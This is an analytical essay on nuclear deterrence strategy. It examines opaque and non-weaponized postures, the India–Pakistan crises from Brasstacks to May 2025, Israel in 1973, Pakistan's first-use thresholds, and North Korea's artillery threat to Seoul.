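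Jasjit Singh, a retired Indian air force officer who ran a defense institute in New Delhi, used the term recessed deterrence for a low level of readiness in which a country keeps the parts of its weapons and the means to deliver them, and can turn them into a working arsenal within a known time. A country can maintain this posture openly.

George Perkovich, an American analyst, proposed non-weaponized deterrence in "A Nuclear Third Way in South Asia", a 1993 article in Foreign Policy. This is an arms control arrangement, so a state can't adopt it alone. As Perkovich explains in *Three Models for Nuclear Policy in South Asia*, India and Pakistan would both promise not to assemble or deploy nuclear weapons, but each would keep the material and knowledge to build them if the other threatened it. They would first verify that neither had deployed missiles or modified its aircraft to carry bombs.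 They would then agree on how much preparation to allow, and finally try to lengthen each step between a crisis and a nuclear launch.

Perkovich's plan conflicts with opacity because inspectors who confirm that the bombs are unassembled may also learn where the parts are. Perkovich wanted to build on the 1988 agreement not to attack nuclear installations, under which India and Pakistan exchange lists of their facilities. Such lists reassure a rival that means no harm, but a rival planning a first strike could also use them.

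### How the threat is supposed to work

To be deterred, a potential attacker has to believe that its rival could assemble and deliver a bomb, and that a first strike would probably miss some of the parts because the attacker doesn't know where they all are. Suppose the attacker sees an 80 percent chance that the rival has the parts for several bombs, a 50 percent chance that enough of them would survive an attack, and a 30 percent chance that the rival could then assemble and deliver one. The chance of retaliation is the product of the three, or 12 percent. That may be enough to deter an attack if losing a city would be much worse than anything the attacker could gain. But if any of the three chances is close to zero, there is almost no threat of retaliation.

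Keeping weapons in pieces can also make them easier to eliminate. Suppose a state has five bombs, and its enemy has an even chance of finding and destroying any one hiding place:

| Storage | Chance that no usable bomb survives |
|---|---|
| Five assembled bombs in five places | 3% |
| Each bomb split between two places, with interchangeable parts | 6% |
| Each bomb split between two places, with parts that fit only that bomb | 24% |
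| All the nuclear cores in one place and everything else in another | 75% |

These figures overstate how safe the defender is because they treat each search as independent, when one good spy could reveal several sites. They also leave out the aircraft, which are harder to hide than the bomb parts. The number of hiding places protects the force, and taking the weapons apart helps only if it makes them easier to hide.

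Perkovich worried most about ballistic missiles. An aircraft takes time to prepare and can turn back, but a missile could hit the other side's nuclear facilities with hardly any warning, and a state that feared this would want its weapons assembled in advance. Sundarji, a former Indian army chief writing in the same collection, thought instead that Pakistani short-range missiles would only make deterrence in South Asia more stable. Perkovich was thinking about the threat missiles posed to the other side's hidden weapons, while Sundarji seems to have been thinking about whether Pakistan could deliver its own weapons.

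### Brasstacks, 1986–87

In the winter of 1986–87, India held a huge military exercise called Brasstacks in the desert near Pakistan. Pakistani commanders feared it was cover for an invasion and moved armored forces into position to threaten Indian Punjab. India then rushed troops to the border. Early in 1987, the two governments agreed to pull back.

A. Q. Khan, who ran the enrichment plant at Kahuta, and President Zia ul-Haq both hinted strongly that Pakistan could build a bomb, but *Perception, Politics and Security in South Asia* (Chari, Cheema and Cohen, 2003) points out that they did so after the crisis was over. This timing makes it hard to accept the belief of many Pakistanis that their nuclear capability deterred India from attacking. Indian leaders may have heard similar warnings privately, or guessed. But the political scientist Devin Hagerty, who is generally optimistic about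 nuclear deterrence, concludes in *The Consequences of Nuclear Proliferation* that the two countries nearly went to war, partly because Pakistan's capability was still at an early stage.

### The 1990 crisis

In early 1990 an uprising in Indian-controlled Kashmir, which Pakistan supported, led to another confrontation. Indian officers thought Pakistani troops had stayed near the border after a large exercise, and Indian tanks training in Rajasthan alarmed Pakistani officers. Each army considered its own movements defensive. American intelligence put the chance of war at 10 to 20 percent, and in May President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to both capitals.

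The journalist Seymour Hersh made this crisis famous in a 1993 New Yorker article, which reported that Pakistan's army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg, had ordered technicians to assemble nuclear weapons and that Pakistan had armed F-16s ready. Chari and colleagues interviewed officials from all three countries and found the account largely inaccurate. The American air attaché in Islamabad called the F-16 story silly, because satellites could not see into the concrete shelters where Pakistan kept the planes.

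Hagerty (1995), in *Nuclear Deterrence in South Asia*, also rejects Hersh's story but thinks nuclear weapons mattered. He argues that India and Pakistan avoided war because each knew that the other could build a bomb and that any fighting might become nuclear. He adds that no leader of a nuclear state has ever launched a pre-emptive strike when nuclear retaliation was possible.

The best evidence for Hagerty's view is a comparison with 1965. That year Pakistan sent infiltrators into Kashmir, and India sent its army across the ceasefire line to destroy their bases. In 1990 India fought the insurgents only on its own side. K. Subrahmanyam, an influential Indian strategist, attributed the difference to mutual nuclear caution, and Sundarji said he had no doubt that the nuclear balance had kept India from attacking across the Punjab border. But both men supported an Indian bomb and were explaining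 the crisis afterward. India also had a weak coalition government and an uprising to deal with, which were reasons enough to avoid a war.

Other Indian officials firmly told Chari and colleagues that a Pakistani nuclear threat had not entered their calculations. The political leaders seem to have been more worried. Conversations with Pakistan's foreign minister, Yaqub Khan, alarmed Prime Minister V. P. Singh and his foreign minister, Inder Gujral, although it is unclear whether Khan made a nuclear threat.

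Most Pakistani officials thought that India's program was very advanced. Indian officials thought that Pakistan had few or no usable bombs, and that India could survive a nuclear attack and then destroy Pakistan with conventional forces. Rajiv Gandhi's government had ordered the military to plan for that. If these accounts are right, Pakistan was much more convinced of India's nuclear capability than India was of Pakistan's, and fear of nuclear attack did less to restrain India than Hagerty thinks.

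Fetter (1996), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the 1990 Indo-Pakistani Crisis*, makes a different objection, that a few crises without a nuclear war can't show that the risk is acceptably low. If each crisis carried a 5 percent risk of nuclear war, ten in a row would still pass without one about 60 percent of the time. He compares inferring safety from past crises with NASA's reasoning before the Challenger disaster, when 24 successful launches seemed to prove that the space shuttle was safe.

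### Deterring with a bomb that can't be delivered

People who should have known the size of India's arsenal in 1990 gave conflicting accounts of it. Beg claimed that India had 60 or 70 devices by 1989. Subrahmanyam and an unnamed source told Perkovich that between 1988 and 1990 India had prepared at least two dozen weapons for quick assembly. But officials in authority during the crisis told Chari and colleagues that India had no nuclear weapon it could deliver.

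The last version fits Kampani's findings in *New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey* (2014) that India could not deliver nuclear weapons reliably until 1994–95, and that its leaders did not make them militarily operational until 1999. A device that explodes in a test shaft still needs much more development before a pilot can carry it safely, arm it in flight and drop it on a target.

India chose the French Mirage 2000 to deliver its nuclear weapons. In *Author's Response to H-Diplo*, a reply to a critic, Kampani explains that the government never asked the air force to assess the plane for nuclear missions or to master its computer code. The air force had taken about five years to rewrite the code of an older aircraft, the Jaguar, and the Mirage's electronic flight controls made the job harder. Officials feared that a leak would bring American sanctions or cost India the support of the International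 Monetary Fund, so they kept the bomb secret even from the people who would have had to use it. They made plans by word of mouth, or in pencil on papers that they later destroyed.

Jayita Sarkar objects in South Asian Voices' *Article Review* that much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and that India's limited resources and foreign restrictions on technology could also explain the delay. Kampani replies that money was never the problem, and that India has not declassified the records that could settle the matter. The interviews by Chari and colleagues support his account of 1990, though both studies may have relied on some of the same people. Pakistan was probably not much further along. According to a Pakistani account that nobody has independently confirmed, Pakistan's air force first carried out a mock test of a bomb fitted to an aircraft on July 27, 1990, after the crisis.

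All this is compatible with Hagerty's argument, because a bomb deters through what the rival believes, and Pakistani officials did not know about the trouble with the Mirage. But such deterrence lasts only as long as the rival is misinformed. And if, as seems likely, India's much stronger army was the main reason for Pakistan not to start a war in 1990, Pakistan's belief about India's bomb did little to deter it.

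### Pakistan's signals to Washington

Narang attributes a "catalytic" posture to Pakistan before 1998. Under this posture, Pakistan would let American intelligence see signs of nuclear preparations during a crisis, so that the United States would fear a nuclear war and press India to hold back. Weapons that might not work against India could still be useful in this way, because the crisis would end before anyone learned how good they were.

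Something like this may have happened in 1990. American satellites reportedly photographed heavily guarded trucks leaving Kahuta for military airfields. Chari and colleagues consider it possible that Pakistan staged the movements, since an ordinary convoy would not have attracted attention. South Africa had previously faked nuclear preparations to influence the United States. But no confession or eyewitness account confirms that Pakistan did the same, and some of the traffic may have been a precaution against an Indian air raid on Kahuta.

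The signals may also not have made much difference. The American embassies wanted Washington to step in because they expected tensions to lead to war by the fall, regardless of what the trucks carried. Few Indian or Pakistani leaders thought the Gates mission had been critical in ending the crisis. They gave more credit to the two embassies and to improved talks between their own officials.

Pakistan's posture also depended on an American interest that was fading. During the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the rebels fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan, so it gave Pakistan aid while American intelligence agencies collected evidence of the nuclear program. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush could no longer certify, as American law required, that Pakistan had no nuclear weapon, and most aid stopped. American officials denied any link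 between this decision and the crisis. Still, Pakistan was in an awkward position, because the evidence most likely to make American diplomats intervene also showed that Pakistan had broken its promises.

### Israel and the war of 1973

Israel built its nuclear reactor at Dimona with French help and, according to Avner Cohen's history *Israel and the Bomb*, improvised its first nuclear devices just before the war of June 1967. It has said publicly since the 1960s that it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Cohen describes a 1969 understanding between Prime Minister Golda Meir and President Nixon that the United States would tolerate the arsenal as long as Israel neither tested nor announced it.

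On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, although both governments had reason to believe that it had nuclear weapons or could quickly assemble them. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal, and Syrian tanks broke through on the Golan Heights. Both countries attacked land that Israel had captured in 1967, and Egypt planned to seize a strip along the canal that its anti-aircraft missiles could cover.

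Some writers conclude that Israel's nuclear arsenal kept the war limited, because Egypt and Syria did not dare to threaten Israel's survival. This is possible, but Egypt's conventional weakness explains its limited plan about as well. The Egyptian army could not have gone much further in any case, and it lost heavily when it advanced beyond its missile cover on October 14.

What Israel did with those weapons during the war is also disputed. Arnan Azaryahu, a political adviser, recalled decades later that Defense Minister Moshe Dayan had suggested preparing a nuclear demonstration on the second day and that Meir refused. Hersh claimed in his 1991 book *The Samson Option* that Israel had armed missiles and aircraft and used the threat to blackmail Nixon into sending supplies. Elbridge Colby, Avner Cohen and others concluded in a 2013 study for CNA, an American research organization, that the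 United States probably did notice some activity involving Israel's Jericho missiles, but that it was most likely a precaution. They found no sign that it had much influence on American policy. Washington had other reasons to send weapons, since Israel was running short and the Soviet Union was resupplying Egypt and Syria.

If Israel was trying to send a signal, even specialists with access to former officials could not establish its meaning forty years later.

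Israel's nuclear arsenal did not deter Iraq from firing conventional missiles at Israeli cities in 1991. Sundarji mentions the argument that fear of nuclear retaliation stopped Saddam Hussein from using chemical warheads. But the United States was also threatening severe retaliation, so it is hard to say how much Israel's weapons contributed.

### What hiding weapons gains and costs

An attacker can photograph and count missile silos, but a bomb core is small enough to store almost anywhere. Chari and colleagues judge that in 1990 Pakistan could not have located all of India's nuclear devices, and that India would have found it very difficult to locate Pakistan's, especially if Pakistan had moved them from the assembly site. Neither government expected the other to attempt a disarming strike.

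Unassembled weapons are also much less likely to go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands in usable form. A false alarm is less dangerous because nobody can fire them within minutes. Opacity made it politically easier for Arab governments to tolerate Israel's bomb without building their own, and it spared India and Pakistan sanctions for as long as the United States was willing to overlook their weapons programs.

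Fetter's main concern is that an attacker that can't see a rival's weapons may overestimate their number, but may also underestimate it and feel free to attack. He notes that American officers became much less interested in preventive war as they learned more about the Soviet arsenal. The Indian officials who dismissed Pakistan's bomb in 1990 could have made the mistake of underestimating a rival, particularly if Pakistan had been closer to a working weapon than they thought.

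Secrecy also excludes people who would catch errors. The Soviet Union sent its missiles to Cuba so secretly that it failed to camouflage the sites properly. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Relations in South Asia* (2000) notes that nuclear ambiguity allowed leaders in India and Pakistan to put off decisions about deployment and command. Delay saves money and trouble in peacetime, but it risks leaving leaders to decide during a crisis who may order a nuclear attack.

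As with China's stored warheads, low readiness can become a problem in a crisis, because assembling the bombs may look like preparing to use them. Perkovich acknowledges that both sides might always be tempted to rush to assemble theirs. He answers that countries hostile enough to cheat would probably never have signed the agreement. This answer doesn't help much if relations go bad ten years after they sign.

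### Conditions for deterring with hidden weapons

Hidden weapons can deter a rival only if it has reason to believe they exist, so a state that kept its program perfectly secret could not deter anyone with it. Repeated public warnings from the United States about Pakistan's nuclear program made the program more credible in New Delhi.

The state also needs enough separate hiding places and a way to bring the parts together after an attack. Both are harder to achieve if the rival has fast, accurate missiles or good sources inside the program. In South Asia before 1998, slow delivery and poor intelligence on both sides made hiding easier.

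Like other small arsenals, hidden weapons are most useful against a threat to the state's survival. They did not stop Egypt and Syria from trying to recover lost territory, or Pakistan from supporting the insurgents in Kashmir.

A state that wants to use its weapons to bring in a protector needs one that cares about the outcome, can influence the other side and will tolerate the weapons. The United States met all three conditions for Pakistan during the Soviet war in Afghanistan, but by the end of 1990 it no longer tolerated the weapons.

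## Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons first

In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistan tested its own within weeks. Pakistan no longer had to hide its bomb, but it couldn't count on the United States to rescue it in a crisis. It turned to asymmetric escalation, the threat to use nuclear weapons early in a conflict. A threat to retaliate only against a nuclear attack would not have been enough, because India could win a war with conventional forces alone.

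### Thresholds, battlefield missiles and control

Pakistan has never published a full nuclear doctrine. In January 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of its nuclear forces, described its thresholds to two visiting Italian physicists. As Yusuf and Zeb (2026) report in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, Pakistan would use nuclear weapons if India did any of the following:

- seized a large part of its territory
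- destroyed a large part of its army or air force
- strangled its economy
- destabilized it politically or created large-scale subversion inside the country

Kidwai gave no figures, so an Indian commander can't know how far it would be safe to advance. Lahore, one of Pakistan's largest cities, is only about 15 miles from the border. Zeb and Yusuf, a former Pakistani national security adviser, read the list as reassurance because it describes fairly extreme circumstances. The list may both deter and reassure, but it is so vague that India could cross a threshold without realizing it.

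Pakistan later adopted "full spectrum deterrence", which threatens a nuclear response at every level of fighting, and developed the Nasr, a missile with a range of 70 kilometers. It is hard to believe that Pakistan would destroy Delhi over a few miles of desert, since India would destroy Pakistani cities in return. A threat to fire a small nuclear weapon at Indian tanks inside Pakistan is somewhat more credible. But the Nasr has to be close to the fighting to be useful, where Indian troops could overrun it or Indian aircraft could destroy it, so its commanders might have to fire early or lose it. *Deterrence Stability and Escalation Control in South Asia* (Krepon and Thompson, 2013) says that such weapons leave "much to chance".

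A battlefield missile is also useless if its crew can't get permission to fire. If Indian attacks had a 50 percent chance of cutting the crew off from headquarters, requiring headquarters' approval would halve the threat. Letting officers in the field decide would restore the threat. But if 20 units had this authority, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake or without good reason during a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 2 percent.

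Dispersing the missiles makes them harder for India to destroy, but it also moves warheads from guarded storage onto the road, where a thief or disloyal guard would have a better chance of stealing them. Krepon and Thompson noted in 2013 that Pakistan had more internal violence than any country outside a civil war except Iraq.

The size of these dangers depends on how ready the weapons are. Narang thinks the procedures Pakistan uses to make its threat credible put the safety and security of its weapons at risk. Yusuf and Zeb describe a force that would need several preparatory steps before it could fire, and they find no public evidence that Pakistan began those steps in any of the five crises they studied between 2001 and 2025. If they are right, accidents are less likely than Narang fears, but India also has less reason to expect nuclear use early in a war.

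India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, although it reserves the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with them. It does not distinguish between battlefield nuclear weapons and larger ones, and its 2003 doctrine threatens massive retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian forces anywhere. If India carried out that threat, using the Nasr would gain Pakistan nothing. But an Indian prime minister might well hesitate to destroy Pakistani cities, and risk Indian ones, because a small weapon had hit Indian tanks on Pakistani soil. India's posture is easier to manage in peacetime, since civilians can keep tight control of weapons that India does not need to fire first.

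### Narang's two tests

Narang's 2009/10 article compares the rivalry before and after Pakistan changed its posture in 1998, while India's posture, by his coding, stayed the same.

In a 2014 book, Narang counted the crises of 1986–87 and 1990 as deterrence failures for Pakistan because its posture had not kept India from deploying troops. He counted the crises of 1999, 2001–02 and 2008 as successes because India was cautious. Alexander Montgomery, one of three reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015), objected that nuclear weapons can't reasonably be expected to stop a country from moving troops within its own territory. India didn't invade Pakistan in the earlier crises either, so if the test is whether India invaded, Pakistan's old posture did as well as the new one.

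Montgomery also questioned Narang's decision to code India as having an assured retaliation posture from 1974, although it had no finished weapons until 1988. The coding matters because, according to Kampani, India's leaders made their weapons operational only in 1999. India's nuclear force therefore changed at about the same time as Pakistan's posture, and the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

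Narang's statistical study *What Does it Take to Deter?* (2013) classified regional nuclear powers by their nuclear posture, not only by whether they had the bomb. It examined how often other states started conflicts with each power and how far those conflicts escalated. Narang found that only asymmetric escalation deterred both the start of conflicts and their escalation. Even assured retaliation failed to deter intense conventional attacks.

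The version in his book covers more than a million pairs of states, but it offers little evidence for a general rule about asymmetric escalation, because only two of its six regional powers, France and Pakistan, have ever had that posture. France has had it for decades longer than Pakistan, has NATO allies, and has had no clear enemy since 1991.

Andrew Coe, another reviewer in the roundtable, called the statistics the book's "weakest link" because Narang's model left out severe threats from neighbors, which could affect both a state's choice of posture and its chance of being attacked. Narang replied that he had included a measure of the conventional balance, which is closely related. He also argued that threatened states are the most likely to choose asymmetric escalation, so his results probably understate how well it works. The reply is reasonable for Pakistan but weaker for France, whose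 allies might have prevented an attack regardless of its posture. Narang wrote that the statistical results "do not provide valid causal inferences", and he relies on them only together with evidence from the crises.

### Whether nuclear weapons invite small wars

Glenn Snyder pointed out in the 1960s that a stable nuclear balance might make smaller wars more likely. If both sides are confident that nobody will use nuclear weapons, they can fight conventionally with less fear. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) tested it with a new dataset of nuclear capabilities and found that several measures of nuclear stability were associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict.

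The political scientist S. Paul Kapur argued in his 2007 book *Dangerous Deterrent* that Pakistan can risk limited attacks on India because India fears that a large response would lead to nuclear war. If escalation were unlikely, he reasoned, India could answer a Pakistani incursion with its stronger army, and Pakistan would have little reason to start one. The fear of nuclear war also draws in foreign governments, which may help Pakistan.

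The two arguments can be reconciled. Pakistan needs the nuclear risk to be low when it starts a small conflict and high if India responds with a large attack. A threat to use nuclear weapons first, but only when the country is in serious danger, produces roughly this combination. Narang also concludes that the posture allowed Pakistan to pursue its territorial aims more aggressively, which made crises more frequent and intense.

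India can get around the threat by keeping its responses small. Suppose India would gain 10 units from a successful invasion and 1 unit from a few air strikes, but would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war. If an invasion carried a 5 percent risk of nuclear war, the expected loss would be 50 units, so India should not invade. If the air strikes carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be only 0.1 units, so India should go ahead with them.

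*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear rival by conventional means, but that keeping its response small enough to stay below the rival's nuclear thresholds makes military success harder. An asymmetric escalation posture lowers those thresholds. India has handled this trade-off differently in each of its six crises with Pakistan since the tests.

| Crisis | Furthest Indian military action | What India held back from |
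|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Ground and air attacks on Pakistani soldiers on India's side of the line in Kashmir | Crossing the line |
| 2001–02 | Mobilizing nearly 800,000 troops | Attacking across the line or the border |
| Mumbai, 2008 | Putting the air force on alert | Any strike on Pakistan |
| Uri, 2016 | Commando raids just across the line | Strikes outside Kashmir |
| Balakot, 2019 | An air strike on Pakistan proper | Missile strikes it had threatened |
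| May 2025 | Missile strikes on air bases across Pakistan | A ground attack |

### Restraint from 1999 to 2008

In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain heights near Kargil, on India's side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. From there they threatened the road that supplies Indian troops in Ladakh. Pakistan claimed that the soldiers were Kashmiri militants. India attacked uphill and sent in aircraft, but ordered its pilots not to cross the line. After India lost two aircraft and a helicopter, Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal". Two days later, a spokesman denied that the foreign secretary had meant nuclear weapons.

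Bruce Riedel, an American official at the time, later wrote that US intelligence had picked up signs of Pakistani nuclear preparations. Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, denied them.

Fear of escalation may have kept India on its own side of the line, and fighting that way probably led to more Indian deaths. But the restraint won India foreign support. China publicly advised a return to the old positions, and President Clinton refused to help Pakistan. By July 26 India had cleared the heights. Pakistan hasn't tried to take territory again, and Sood thinks this is because it learned from the fighting that nuclear weapons would not protect such an attempt.

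On December 13, 2001, gunmen from groups based in Pakistan attacked India's parliament. India mobilized for war and planned a January commando operation across the Line of Control, but called it off. In May, another attack killed more than 30 people, many of them soldiers' relatives, at an Indian army camp, and war again seemed close. Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles in four days.

Brajesh Mishra, India's national security adviser at the time, later said he had been fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if India crossed the border. He thought it "uncertain, perhaps doubtful" that Pakistan would actually use them, but he expected all-out war. The nuclear threat was therefore only one reason India held back. India's reserve formations took more than a month to reach the front, and Pakistan could deploy first because its troops had less distance to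 cover. The United States also wanted Pakistani troops on the Afghan border and pressed both governments to avoid a war.

India withdrew most of its troops in October 2002. The mobilization had cost about $1.5 billion and led to 798 casualties. But American officials had got Pakistan to promise to stop infiltration into Kashmir, and infiltration did fall sharply for a while. Indian strategists then discussed a plan known as Cold Start, in which brigade-sized units would make quick, shallow attacks before Pakistan could prepare. Officials said India had not adopted the plan, but Pakistan still used it to justify the Nasr missile.

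In November 2008, ten gunmen from the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba killed 174 people in Mumbai. The plan played no part in the crisis that followed, and India launched no strike. Pakistani leaders made no nuclear threats, but they had chosen military sites in India for immediate conventional retaliation.

Sood spoke to several people who were in Delhi at the time and heard two explanations for India's inaction. Some believed Pakistan's first-use policy had deterred India. Others said India couldn't hit the group's headquarters precisely enough to avoid killing bystanders, and preferred to let foreign governments pressure Pakistan. The second explanation fits what happened next, because India began to strike once it had better means and a more aggressive government.

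The Mumbai attacks also showed how easily a crisis could escalate by mistake, even without a nuclear signal. While they were under way, Pakistan's president took a phone call from a man who claimed to be India's foreign minister and threatened war. Pakistan's military began extra preparations. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, established hours later that the call was a hoax.

### Raids and air strikes, 2016 and 2019

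In September 2016, militants killed 19 soldiers at an Indian army camp in Uri. Ten days later, five Indian teams crossed the Line of Control along a front of more than 150 kilometers, attacked what India called launch pads for militants, and returned before dawn. Both armies had made small raids before, but this time India announced the operation and told Pakistan it had ended.

Pakistan denied that any raid had taken place, which spared its government pressure to retaliate. The denial ended the crisis but may have weakened deterrence, because some Indian officials concluded that India could raid again.

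India went further after a suicide bomber killed more than 40 Indian paramilitary troops in February 2019. Twelve Mirage 2000 jets bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot, in Pakistan proper. India had not bombed Pakistan proper since the war of 1971. The Mirage can also carry nuclear weapons, so Pakistani leaders could have mistaken the raid for the start of a nuclear attack. They waited for daylight to see what India had hit, which was little more than vegetation, according to Yusuf and Zeb.

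The next day Pakistani aircraft attacked in Indian Kashmir. Yusuf and Zeb say the pilots locked onto military targets and deliberately dropped their weapons about 500 yards away. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan captured an Indian pilot.

India's ambassador in Islamabad said that India then prepared to fire conventional missiles, and that Pakistan knew of nine. Pakistan drew attention to a meeting of its National Command Authority, the body that controls its nuclear weapons. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo recalled Indian officials saying that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons, while Pakistan's army chief told another American official that India had moved first. American diplomats took several hours to persuade each side that the other wasn't preparing for nuclear war.

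Pakistan returned the pilot on March 1, and India didn't fire the missiles. India's ambassador credited the missile threat, while Yusuf and Zeb credit Pakistan's promise to strike back, so on either account the threats that mattered most at the end were conventional.

### The fighting of May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, a resort in Indian Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which called for an international investigation. India suspended the treaty that divides the water of the Indus river system, on which Pakistan depends. Pakistan's National Security Committee said that any diversion of Pakistan's water would be an act of war, and promised a response "across the complete spectrum of National Power". The statement was probably the closest thing to a nuclear threat in the crisis. It matches Kidwai's economic threshold, which Pakistan had also cited in 2002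 when an Indian minister talked about scrapping the treaty.

Early on May 7 India struck nine places, including the headquarters of two militant groups in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. The attack lasted 25 minutes. India informed Pakistan's military that it had avoided military targets and would stop unless Pakistan escalated. Pakistan said that the strikes had killed 31 civilians and that it had shot down five Indian aircraft. India denied the losses at first, but at the end of May its most senior officer, General Anil Chauhan, acknowledged that it had lost some jets.

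For three nights both sides used drones and missiles while their pilots stayed in their own airspace. Indian and Pakistani accounts differ on who first attacked air bases. According to Sood, Pakistan attacked 26 targets on the night of May 9, damaging four Indian air force stations, and India responded the next morning by hitting nine Pakistani airfields. According to Yusuf and Zeb, India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan before Pakistan launched its main operation on May 10. Either way, India had now openly attacked Pakistan's armed forces across the country, after years of claiming to strike only militants.

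These attacks came closer to Kidwai's military threshold than anything India had done since 1998, but they destroyed far less than a large part of Pakistan's air force. India sent no ground troops into Pakistan, so it came nowhere near the territorial threshold. A ceasefire took effect at 5 p.m. on May 10.

President Trump has repeatedly claimed that he prevented a nuclear war. But Sood, a former Indian diplomat, and Yusuf and Zeb, writing from Pakistan, find almost no nuclear signaling in the crisis, though they agree on very little else about it. Prime Minister Narendra Modi nonetheless told Indians on May 12 that "nuclear blackmail" would not deter them. He may have meant Pakistan's general nuclear posture, since Pakistan had made hardly any specific threats.

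The disputed episode involves another meeting of the National Command Authority. Vice President JD Vance had said on May 8 that the war was none of America's business. Within about a day, American officials saw signs of further strikes and heard that Pakistan was scheduling the meeting. Vance called Modi, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to both governments. Pakistan's defense minister said on May 10 that no meeting had taken place. Yusuf and Zeb say that the prime minister had called a meeting and then canceled it.

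If Pakistan meant the summons to bring Washington in, it worked very quickly, and Pakistan was still using its nuclear weapons partly as it had before 1998, to alarm an outside power. But the Americans were also reacting to the attacks on air bases, and a government under missile attack has ordinary reasons to convene the people who control its nuclear weapons.

Both countries have since prepared for a larger conventional fight. Modi said that India had only paused its operation, would treat any terrorist attack as an act of war, and would make no distinction between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. In August he announced a program to build a nationwide air defense shield, and Pakistan announced a new army rocket force for conventional missiles. More conventional missiles would let Pakistan answer Indian strikes without using nuclear weapons, but India might not know whether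 an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

India also has to plan for Chinese help to Pakistan. Sood cites early assessments that China gave Pakistan critical real-time information during the fighting.

### Whether India wants to disarm Pakistan

A limited strike could expose India to nuclear retaliation if it misjudges Pakistan's nuclear threshold. India could try to remove that danger by destroying Pakistan's nuclear forces before Pakistan could use them. Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang argued in International Security in early 2019 that India was developing options for such a strike. They cited more accurate missiles, better surveillance, missile defenses and comments by senior figures. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, had written in 2016 of a "gray area" in which India might strike first if it was certain that an enemy was about to launch.

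The Indian political scientist Rajesh Rajagopalan found this evidence weak. Sood lists Indian work on maneuverable warheads, missiles with several warheads, and sealed canisters that shorten launch preparations, but a country might want all of these to protect its deterrent against China. Retired officials' remarks also don't commit a government, and India hasn't withdrawn its no-first-use pledge.

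A disarming strike by India looks very risky. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in January 2025 that India had about 180 warheads and Pakistan about 170. If India aimed two warheads at each of 50 Pakistani targets, it would have only about 80 left to deter China, which has more than 600. Even if each target had an independent 95 percent chance of being destroyed, there would be about a 92 percent chance that at least one survived. India could save warheads by using conventional missiles, and those it fired in May 2025 did reach well-defended bases. But hitting an airfield is much easier than finding a mobile launcher.

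Pakistan may react to the possibility anyway, by dispersing its weapons sooner and letting more people fire them. India might take this for preparations to launch, and Menon thought India might strike first in that situation.

### Benefits, costs and conditions

India has not invaded Pakistan since 1998, despite severe provocations. It didn't do so between 1971 and 1998 either, so the posture can't fully explain India's restraint. The best evidence that the posture has had an effect is the testimony of officials such as Mishra, who expected a nuclear threat and took it into account. The posture is also cheaper than matching India's army. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* uses a formal model to show that a defender that deters by punishing the attacker can manage with fewer conventional forces if the attacker must consider the risk of accidental nuclear escalation.

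In return, Pakistan accepted a risk of accident, theft or mistaken use that nobody can measure well. Shaw points out in *Posture Matters, but Stability Matters More* that Narang's study has no data on inadvertent use, so Narang can count the conflicts a nuclear posture prevents but can't measure the danger it adds. Narang agrees that most states should avoid Pakistan's posture. He suggests that the United States or China give Pakistan technology to prevent unauthorized launches, and warns that Indian plans for rapid attack will make Pakistan rely even more on nuclear weapons.

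A threat to use nuclear weapons first is believable only from a state that could lose a conventional war. Coe notes that Israel after 1991 could defeat its neighbors without nuclear weapons, so threatening to use them early would have gained it nothing. The attack being deterred must also endanger the country itself. India's raids and strikes did not endanger Pakistan in this way, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons as India made them larger over nine years.

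Pakistan's nuclear weapons have to survive long enough to be used, and someone has to have the authority to fire them while under attack. India has to believe that it can stop before Pakistan fires. In 2016 and 2019, India could announce a limited strike and wait for Pakistan's reply, and in 2025 both governments accepted a ceasefire when American officials pressed them. Stopping becomes harder if India believes that Pakistan is about to launch.

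## Seoul within artillery range and the 2017 debate on striking North Korea

Pakistan's threat of first use depends on working nuclear weapons. North Korea could threaten Seoul, the South Korean capital, long before it had any, because the city is within range of artillery north of the border. The most likely attacker was the United States, whose cities North Korea could not reach until recently, but North Korea could hope that this threat to an American ally would deter the United States from bombing North Korean nuclear plants.

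The artillery threat deters an attacker only if the attacker expects the guns to fire before it can destroy them, and cares about the people in range or needs their government's help. The attacker must also believe that North Korea would open fire, even though this would probably start a war that the regime could not survive. That is easy to believe if the attacker is already trying to overthrow the regime, which would then have little left to lose, but harder after a strike on one reactor or launch pad. CSIS's *Inferring from signaling* calls North Korea's approach deterrence by risk, because the North can neither make an American strike fail nor retaliate massively, but can make the consequences of a strike much worse.

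### The guns and their range

The northern neighborhoods of Seoul are about 30 kilometers from North Korean territory. North Korea has more than 21,000 artillery pieces, but *Lost Seoul?* (Anderson and Press, 2025) says only two main types can reach the city. The Koksan, a 170-millimeter gun, fires an ordinary shell up to 40 kilometers and a rocket-assisted one up to 60. The other is a truck that launches 12 or 22 rockets within a minute or two. These rockets have a range of 40 to 60 kilometers.

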